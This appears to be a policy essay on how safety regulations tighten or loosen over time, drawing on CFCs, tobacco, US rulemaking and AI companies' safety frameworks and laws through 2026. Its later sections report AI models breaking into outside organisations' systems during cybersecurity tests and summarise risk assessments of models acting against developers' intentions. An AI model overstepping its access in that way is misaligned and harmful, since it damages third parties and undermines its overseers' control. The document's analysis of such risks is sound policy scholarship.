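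A popular explanation for DuPont's support for limits on CFCs is that it wanted to sell substitutes. The *Du Pont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) gives this some support, because in it the company complained that neither the market nor regulation had given enough incentive to adopt alternatives. Customers had no reason to pay more for a new chemical while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers more profitable markets at a time when CFCs were becoming less profitable.

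But DuPont did not have a full set of substitutes in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company had introduced them for some uses, such as foam packaging and cleaning electronic circuits. DuPont warned that architects might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes if other substitutes were not ready in time. So the availability of substitutes doesn't explain the timing of the decision.

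New scientific evidence explains the date better. In mid-March, between DuPont's two statements, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to CFCs. DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. The report also made it riskier to keep selling CFCs, because people with skin cancer might later sue a company that had known of the danger. There is less direct evidence for this legal motive than for the other two.

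These explanations are compatible. Smith (1998) describes DuPont as responding to changing facts but judging them by their effect on shareholders. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont faced the threat of a US-only law, which would have restricted it while leaving its European competitors free to sell CFCs. An international agreement would restrict them too. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasises that chemical companies had power because governments depended on their technology. He accepts that regulation encouraged innovation but thinks accounts that start with governments understate the companies' role.

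### Philip Morris and the 2007 date

Philip Morris fought the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s but later supported the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the agency that power. Many public health groups also supported the Act, like the Baptists in Yandle's theory, who back a rule for moral reasons. Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand.

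The 2009 Tobacco Control Act exempted products on the market on 15 February 2007 from review. A company that wanted to sell a new cigarette needed the FDA's permission, which it usually got by showing that the product was substantially equivalent to an older one, much as makers of medical devices do. The Act also restricted advertising, which new brands need more than famous ones. These provisions protected Philip Morris, the market leader, but the company may also have had other motives for supporting the Act, such as repairing its reputation and getting federal approval for less harmful products.

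Congress also limited how far the FDA could tighten the rules. The agency can reduce the nicotine in cigarettes but cannot require its complete removal or ban all cigarettes. In 2015, Philip Morris and its main competitors sued the FDA over guidance that would have required review of some changes to labels and package sizes, and the companies won in part. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, opposed the FDA's 2022 proposal to ban menthol cigarettes, which the government withdrew in January 2025.

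The 2007 date later became a problem for Altria. In 2016 the FDA extended the Act to electronic cigarettes. Few of these had been on sale in 2007, so most needed a more demanding application. Altria, which by then sold electronic cigarettes, backed a bill to move the date. This fits Yandle's prediction that firms turn against a protective rule when technology changes and the rule begins to restrict them.

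### Support for one step

An established firm may support stricter rules only up to the level it already meets. Suppose a large company spends $10 million a year on safety tests and its small competitors spend nothing. A law requiring those tests costs the large company nothing extra and may drive some competitors out. If the next proposal requires tests costing $40 million a year, the large company would have to spend another $30 million. It would also gain less of an advantage, because the companies that remain after the first law may be of similar size and face similar costs.

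As a result, a rule can tighten once and then become entrenched. The large company has now built a system around the new requirement and gained influence as an early supporter. It may also defend the form of the rule against improvements, as the textile firms did.

A firm may also support a second round of tightening if it has the next technology ready. After DuPont and other producers invested in HCFCs to replace CFCs, they argued for a long phase-out of HCFCs so they could recover their costs. Decades later, Honeywell and Chemours, a company spun off from DuPont, had patented alternatives to HFCs, and both supported the Kigali Amendment. A legislature cannot count on such support, because it depends on what firms happen to have invented.

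### AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on independent checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to benefit themselves. But a developer sincerely concerned about safety might take the same positions. If careful testing delays its product by three months, it may lose customers to a competitor that skips the testing. A rule that binds both firms removes this disadvantage, so support for such a rule is weak evidence of either self-interest or sincere concern.

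Defenders of the rules reply that size thresholds, such as Illinois's $500 million in revenue, spare small entrants. This answers the simplest version of the theory well, because a rule cannot directly raise the costs of firms it does not cover. Such thresholds also fit Stigler's observation that small firms do better in politics than in an unregulated market. Under the US oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

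A threshold that exempts small firms gives less protection to medium-sized ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. The threshold also leaves small companies uncovered, even though one could build a dangerous system. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more models as the technology advances and eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the leading firms as organisations instead.

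Ball proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The first version of SB 813 had a similar design. Certification would be voluntary, but a firm that could not afford it would still face lawsuits that its certified competitors avoided. Yandle noted that industries often prefer statutes to the unpredictable decisions of judges, and legal protection would give large developers a reason to support certification even if it excluded nobody.

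The kind of proof a law requires could matter more than its cost. Ball lists monitoring users for illicit requests as a possible safeguard, but notes that this is often infeasible for developers who release their models for anyone to download. If a safety case had to rely on such monitoring, many of these developers would be unable to comply, while companies that run their models on their own computers could do so easily. The requirement may still have a good safety reason, because people who download a model can often remove its safeguards.

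Developers that already write safety cases could comply with a law requiring documents of a similar standard at little extra cost. Their support for such a law would therefore be weaker evidence of how much tightening they will accept than their position on whether the regulator may reject a safety case or demand stronger proof in later years. Philip Morris, for example, supported the Tobacco Control Act, which also limited the FDA's future powers.

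## What a regulator needs in order to revise a rule

Even when a law allows a regulator to demand stronger proof in later years, the regulator still needs information about how the present rule performs, staff who can judge that information, and political backing against those who would lose from a change. The lack of any one of these can keep an inadequate rule in place.

### Authority, information, staff and backing

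The FDA's first attempt to regulate cigarettes failed because the agency lacked **legal authority**. In 1996 it issued a rule restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes to young people. It had the evidence, the staff to write the rule and President Clinton's support, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had never given it power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009, and the FDA reissued most of the rule within a year.

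German bank supervisors could refuse to approve a bank's internal model, but they did not see the interest rates that would have revealed the model's bias.

The clearest case of a regulator's need for **staff** comes from American gas pipelines. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, describes how the federal pipeline agency checks companies' plans for managing risk. For long-distance gas pipelines, the agency's own auditors use a 132-page manual, interview employees and judge whether the plan works. For local gas networks, the agency depends on state inspectors, whose skills and resources vary widely. It gives them an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of them yes-or-no. One asks whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking threats, which an inspector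 can answer without knowing whether the method is any good. The rules for local networks are also simpler, which explains part of the difference.

OSHA had the authority and years of research but lacked political backing when it issued a standard on repetitive strain and other ergonomic injuries in November 2000. Four months later, Congress and the new president cancelled the standard under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house strike down a recent rule. The Act also bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

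These cases show that strength in three parts of capacity may not make up for weakness in the fourth, though the parts are not fully separate. Congress could have given the FDA power over tobacco in the 1990s and chose not to, so the agency lacked authority partly because political support was lacking.

### The ossification thesis

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires fairly little of a US agency that wants to make or change a rule. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments, and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that this procedure had gathered so many extra steps, analyses and outside reviews that agencies were looking for ways around it. Scholars call this stiffening "ossification."

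Most scholars who write about slow rulemaking blame the courts first. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, explains that judges reject a proposal that does not adequately foreshadow the final rule or disclose the studies behind it. Companies then hire consultants to attack the agency's reasoning in detail, and the agency has to answer each substantial point, because a court may send back the whole rule if the agency ignores one. As a result, proposals for major rules often run to hundreds of pages. In *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, McGarity (2013) told a US Senate subcommittee that an agency that has been through this once has "every incentive to leave well enough alone".

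Jason and Susan Yackee tested the thesis statistically in 2010, using 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Agencies finished most of them well within two years, according to Cary Coglianese's review of the study in Jotwell. Rules that went through White House review were generally finished sooner, even after the researchers allowed for deadlines and departments' budgets. White House review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken unusually long. The Yackees suspected that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will see, in which case the review itself may not save time.

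A second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), went further back and compared rules the Interior Department issued before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification had supposedly set in. The average time from proposal to final rule differed little between the two periods, and the department completed most rules within a year.

Pierce objected that this measure leaves out the work done before a rule is proposed. An earlier study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants had found an average of four years' work before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. If Interior's rules followed the same ratio, one that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven in all. That is a large assumption, since many of Interior's rules were much simpler than EPA's. Pierce also disputed the dividing line, because courts had begun demanding exhaustive explanations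 before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of their other procedural demands in 1973 and 1978.

His main objection was that the thesis had always concerned only the hundred or so rules each year with the largest economic effects, and he acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of those. McGarity conceded that the process works reasonably well even for many major rules, and limited the claim further to "high stakes" rules, such as those that create a new programme or set a costly precedent. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because if researchers identify high-stakes rules partly by how hard companies fight them, they will find that such rules are slow almost by definition.

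### How average rules can move while health standards stall

Suppose an agency issues 1,000 rules, of which 970 take one year and 30 contested ones take eight. The average is 1.2 years. If new court decisions double the time for the contested rules to sixteen years, the average rises by only about three months, to 1.45 years, and the median remains one year. A study of all 1,000 rules would find little ossification, even if the contested rules accounted for most of the lives at stake.

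Figures that time a rule from its proposal leave out the earlier work, which took most of the time for OSHA's silica standard. Silica dust scars the lungs of people who cut stone and concrete, and OSHA expected the standard to save nearly 700 lives a year. The agency put the subject on its agenda in the late 1990s, proposed a rule in 2013 and finished it in 2016. The rule took less than three years from the proposal but more than fifteen in all. Such figures also leave out any rule that an agency abandons before proposing it.

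The two sides may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The Yackees' results are good evidence against the belief that American agencies can no longer make rules, but they provide little evidence about exposure limits, where the affected companies have a lot to lose. OSHA's standards took 93 months on average, which fits the narrower thesis, though some of that delay is due to the extra proof its statute requires.

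Agencies also revise many rules with little difficulty. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, followed 183 rules from EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission and counted 462 later revisions. Agencies often began changing a rule before it had taken effect. Some revisions corrected errors, while others clarified a policy or adapted it to new conditions. Regulated companies prompted many of them, and agencies often made changes without inviting public comment. How hard it is to revise a rule thus depends on who wants the change. A company that asks for a small concession may meet no organised opposition, whereas a proposal to make a limit stricter gives companies a reason to hire lawyers to oppose it.

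### The same obstacles slow a rollback

An agency must go through the same procedure to weaken or repeal a rule, so ossification can protect strong rules as well as weak ones. The Supreme Court decision that Pierce blames for confirming intensive court review stopped a rollback. In 1983, the Court ruled that the Reagan administration had not adequately explained why it had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars.

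A year later, the Court made it easier for agencies to change course by telling judges, in *Chevron*, to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The reading in that case loosened pollution rules by letting some plants add equipment without a New Source Review permit if their total emissions did not rise significantly. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency. Agencies will therefore find it harder to reinterpret an old law, whether to tighten a rule or loosen one.

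President Trump's deregulatory orders have tested how far repealing a rule must follow the same procedure as issuing one. In April 2025 he told agencies to repeal rules that were unlawful under *Loper Bright* and other recent decisions, and to do so without public comment where the law allowed. Several of the main safety rollbacks, including those on chemical accidents, offshore wells and respirators, have still gone through proposal and public comment. EPA tried to avoid that process for its soot limit by going to court, but failed.

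Rules are still easier to weaken than to tighten in at least three ways. First, the Congressional Review Act makes recent rules much easier to cancel than to write, and Congress used it against more than a dozen rules in 2017 and again in 2025. Second, Trump's requirement to remove ten rules for each new one makes it harder to tighten rules but not to repeal them. Third, keeping a rule weak takes no effort, but a strong rule protects people only if officials enforce it. An administration that cannot quickly repeal a limit can grant waivers, miss the deadlines for applying it or inspect fewer workplaces.

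Staff cuts can have a similarly uneven effect. In March 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees. It said the cuts would spare inspectors and the people who review drugs, devices and food, but it did not promise to spare those who write policy and guidance. An agency that protects only its reviewers can keep clearing devices at the usual rate while losing the people who might improve the test for clearing them. The FDA's device centre has since been rehiring, but its three draft guidances on 510(k) remain unfinished.

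### Whether running a weak regime builds capacity

Supporters of an early, weak requirement expect the regulator to learn by operating it. The Transportation Research Board study contains some evidence for this from Norway, where the offshore regulator collects reports of gas leaks, fires and losses of well control, and surveys platform workers. The regulator uses the results to decide which problems it and the companies should give more attention. Such data are especially valuable where disasters are too rare to show whether a rule works. The regulator's combined indicator suggests that the risk of a major accident fell by about half over a decade, but there have been too few major accidents to check this, and the regulations may not have caused the fall.

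However, Norway and Britain recruited expertise rather than waiting for it to accumulate. When they made safety management plans central to offshore regulation, both decided to phase out inspectors who worked from checklists and replace them with engineers and other specialists. Politicians gave the regulators the money and freedom to do it. The Transportation Research Board committee warned that this type of regulation cannot deliver the expected benefits if the regulator lacks the budget or skills to oversee it. The American state inspectors could fill in their yes-or-no forms for years and learn little about which plans prevent explosions.

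The effect on companies may also fade. The committee describes a study of more than 30,000 US factories, which found that state laws requiring companies to plan for pollution prevention cut toxic emissions by about 30%. Six years after a state adopted such a law, its factories no longer showed a statistically significant improvement.

Reviewing routine filings can also take up the staff who would otherwise revise the rule. Suppose a regulator has 100 experts and receives 30 safety cases a year, each needing two person-years of review, which leaves 40 experts to investigate incidents and work on better requirements. If filings grow by 30% a year, reviewing them takes 78 experts after one year and slightly more than 100 after two, so nobody is free to use the experience the regulator has gained. FDA's long delay in classifying old Class III devices while it cleared thousands of other devices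 a year is consistent with this, though the delay had other causes too.

A weak regime therefore seems most likely to improve with experience when the regulator collects data on failures, employs people who can interpret the data, and frees some of those people from reviewing applications.

### The resources of AI oversight bodies

The three best-known government bodies that examine advanced AI models differ greatly in funding and power. The staffing and funding figures below date from 2024 and 2025.

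| Body | Staff and money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff; about €47 million in initial funding | Can demand information, evaluate models and require changes; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None in statute; tests models by agreement |
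| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | None in statute; tests models by agreement |

The AI Office is the only one of the three with legal authority over developers, and its enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Its parent body, the European Commission, can also update, without a new law, the computing threshold that partly determines which models face the strictest duties. But the staff figure covers the whole office, including people who work on research funding and help companies adopt AI, which leaves far fewer to judge a developer's evidence.

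The British institute has the opposite problem. Its technical staff is about as large as that of the invented regulator above and has no compulsory filings to process. It can learn a good deal from testing models but has no power to turn what it learns into a requirement. The American centre also lacks that power, and its predecessor's 2024 allocation was only about an eighth of the British institute's yearly budget.

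Like the offshore regulators of the North Sea, AI regulators would have the advantage of overseeing few companies. The Transportation Research Board committee thought safety cases would be impractical in the United States without far more resources, because it has many more offshore facilities. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, so a hundred specialists could examine each developer closely. This would be harder if each developer submitted a new safety case for every major update, or if the law covered many smaller companies.

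## How AI safety requirements have moved since 2023

AI regulators have had little to enforce so far, because AI companies wrote most of the early requirements themselves. Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Three years is a short record, but companies date each version of their frameworks, so outsiders can follow changes in how strict the requirements are, what they cover and what proof companies must give.

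### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the first version's central pledge that the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. The table draws on the change log in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

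| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Central pledge; full assessments every three months | Baseline |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written argument that a model is far from each danger threshold replaces fixed tests; assessments every six months; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Coverage wider; proof more flexible but less frequent |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Coverage wider; proof weaker |
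| 2.2, May 2025 | Security at the third safety level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Level lower |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Central pledge dropped; regular risk reports, a public roadmap and some outside review added | Level lower; proof stronger |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Proof stronger |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Coverage narrower; proof mixed |

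Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and admitted four shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late, and the new version of the policy doubled the interval between assessments. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and staff had replaced one set of tests without amending the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and a three-day delay is trivial. But a company that writes its own rules can resolve a mismatch by changing either its practice or the rule, and Anthropic relaxed the rule in two of the four cases.

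The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third safety level. Before the change, the policy had excused the company only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument may be right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to accept it before lowering the requirement.

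Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It promises to delay development if necessary in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
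- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then at least match their protections.

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires no delay if two developers are equally advanced and one of them has weak safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Since 2024, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but the 2026 version still set requirements below the 2023 baseline.

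The evidence developers give for safety also became stronger. Anthropic now promises to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether their benefits justify those risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is much like a safety case, though no law required that format. The section on models that might act against their developer's intentions rests on eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It supports several of these with smaller claims and lists the argument's limitations.

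GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also welcomed the candour, but argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and so made future agreements among developers and governments harder. In a second essay, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

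### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and clauses about rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the new version narrowed the framework's coverage by no longer requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI also strengthened the evidence of safety by adding Safeguards Reports, which The Decoder describes as accounts of the company's protections and how well they work.

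The most disputed change was a clause about competitors. OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause set four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

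The last condition is a weak limit by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The condition also becomes easier to meet once the rival's product is on sale, because people who want dangerous help can already get it there. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document was not much of a commitment, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to the most dangerous capabilities.

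Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI relaxed its testing for a related risk. Google DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models, which can be dangerous before any customer has access, for example if a model helps build its successor.

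All three companies have therefore made some protections conditional on what their competitors do. National regulators' similar dependence on one another helped delay the Basel output floor. Such a clause can also strengthen protections, as Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would. However, that promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, whereas OpenAI's clause applies if even one is careless.

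### What the new laws require

| Measure | Starting date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | Wider coverage and stronger proof |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028, postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 | Planned tightening delayed |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Stronger proof |
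| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Stronger proof |
| Illinois's audit duty | 2028 | Stronger proof |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exemption has a fixed end date, unlike the one for old American coal boilers, and developers will probably have withdrawn many of the exempt models by then.

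A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet these duties. Developers that do not sign it must show that they comply in another way. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their most capable models, but a model is exempt if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. This resembles the comparison with a predicate device in American medical device law, and small losses of safety could build up in the same way.

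In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI systems that screen job applicants. These duties had not yet applied, so no existing protection was lost. But most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the delay gives firms longer to bring exempt systems into use.

The EU AI Act requires officials to review its rules but rarely to change them. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to encourage revision of the code of practice, but sets no date. If officials miss a review, or finish one without proposing changes, the text stays the same.

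California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so the law gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. The law sets what developers must document, but largely lets them decide how strict their commitments are. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

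Companies have also separated their legal promises from their more ambitious ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A developer might therefore escape a fine for abandoning a promise made only in its voluntary policy, although SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

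From 2027, California officials must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers, but the legislature does not have to act on the advice. If it left the law's computing-power threshold unchanged while models below that threshold became dangerous, the law would drift, leaving those models uncovered.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the final version dropped this prohibition and largely followed California's law, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. A shared framework saves companies money, but it also makes it harder for another state to choose a different approach, as Pierson's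 theory predicts.

Illinois has gone further in making large developers prove their compliance, by requiring independent audits from 2028. The first version of California's SB 813, by contrast, would have let developers avoid outside scrutiny if they gave up the protection from lawsuits that came with certification.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems, mostly during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Google also reported three, in tests from the previous May, after a newspaper asked about them.

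This series was unusual for an incident shock because the companies themselves supplied much of the information and some of the proposals for stricter rules. In September OpenAI stated that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns.

The US government's main response that month was a voluntary agreement between President Trump and several AI companies, including Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the agreement as a commitment to self-police. It changed no legal requirement, and a company that ignores it faces only political pressure and damage to its reputation.

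Legislatures changed much less than the companies did. California and New York had adopted their laws before the first disclosure. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing provisions for a federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. He also wanted government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and a regulator that could ban a release. These proposals would cover stages of development and use that most present requirements barely address.

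### A threshold reached under the weaker pledge

A test of Anthropic's new policy in November 2026 shows what the February rewrite changed. The policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose that developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

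Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July to require that AI progress accelerate overall. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools restored it to normal, that doubling would not count.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

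Five days later, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, even though the July revision had made it harder to reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had said in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's review may not have been what changed its position.

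Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to meet a higher security standard before continuing with a model that could speed up AI research this dramatically. Under the 2026 policy, reaching the threshold leads mainly to more reporting and review. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. This requirement may not apply yet, because it depends on the abilities of a particular model and the filing concerned the company's overall progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

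METR's work also shows the limits of outside review when the company controls publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are credible, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers still have to trust its judgement, as patients have to trust the FDA when a device's test results are not public.

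Anthropic then did more than its policy required. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he attributed the delay to a higher safety standard rather than any particular incident, and said it could last longer if safety progress was too slow. Scripps News adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, although smaller-scale research continued.

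Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to research more capable successors. Amodei suggested that a law require 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). The difference suggests how much longer a company may be willing to wait if its competitors have to wait too.

The evidence on whether companies have kept their newer promises is mostly favourable but incomplete. Anthropic published its August risk report, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company met a goal for testing its own filters. Anthropic judged this itself, by comparing its automated system with the results of paid outside testers. In September it also promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. McCandlish explained that METR's review was separate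 from this promise, so the review does not show that Anthropic has kept it.

### Who can reverse each change

| Requirement | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Each company |
| Promises under the White House agreement | Each company |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic |
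| Contents of a framework under SB 53 | The developer, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| Duty to publish and follow such a framework | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |
| Independent audits in Illinois | Illinois's legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU legislators |

The upper half of the table contains all the changes that would most directly limit what a company may build. The binding American duties mostly concern documents, incident reports and audits. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks.

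Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Unlike OSHA, it could make revisions quickly and at little expense, which made it easy both to add risk reports and to drop the central pledge. An easy revision process speeds up change in whichever direction the people in charge prefer, and at a company that preference can depend heavily on competitors and investors.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, which adds an indirect restraint because US securities law penalises companies for misleading investors. Its statement about the threshold therefore had firmer legal backing than the policy that defined it. But securities law only requires a company to be truthful about its safety policy, so Anthropic could lawfully weaken the policy again if it told investors. Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day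 it announced the training delay, though other news may have contributed.

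## The case for starting with weak AI safety cases, premise by premise

Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced them as part of stricter requirements that slow its releases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A legislature could require safety cases now, while they are still weak, or wait until they improve.

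### The argument and its starting point

The main text in favour of an early start is by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They argue that developers should not wait for an established method, because writing safety cases is how the method will develop. As an argument for a legal requirement, this needs five premises:

1. Writing and reviewing poor safety cases shows people what is missing.
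2. The lessons reach those who can change the requirement.
3. Those people have the authority and a reason to act.
4. Accepting weak safety cases does not create interests that block change.
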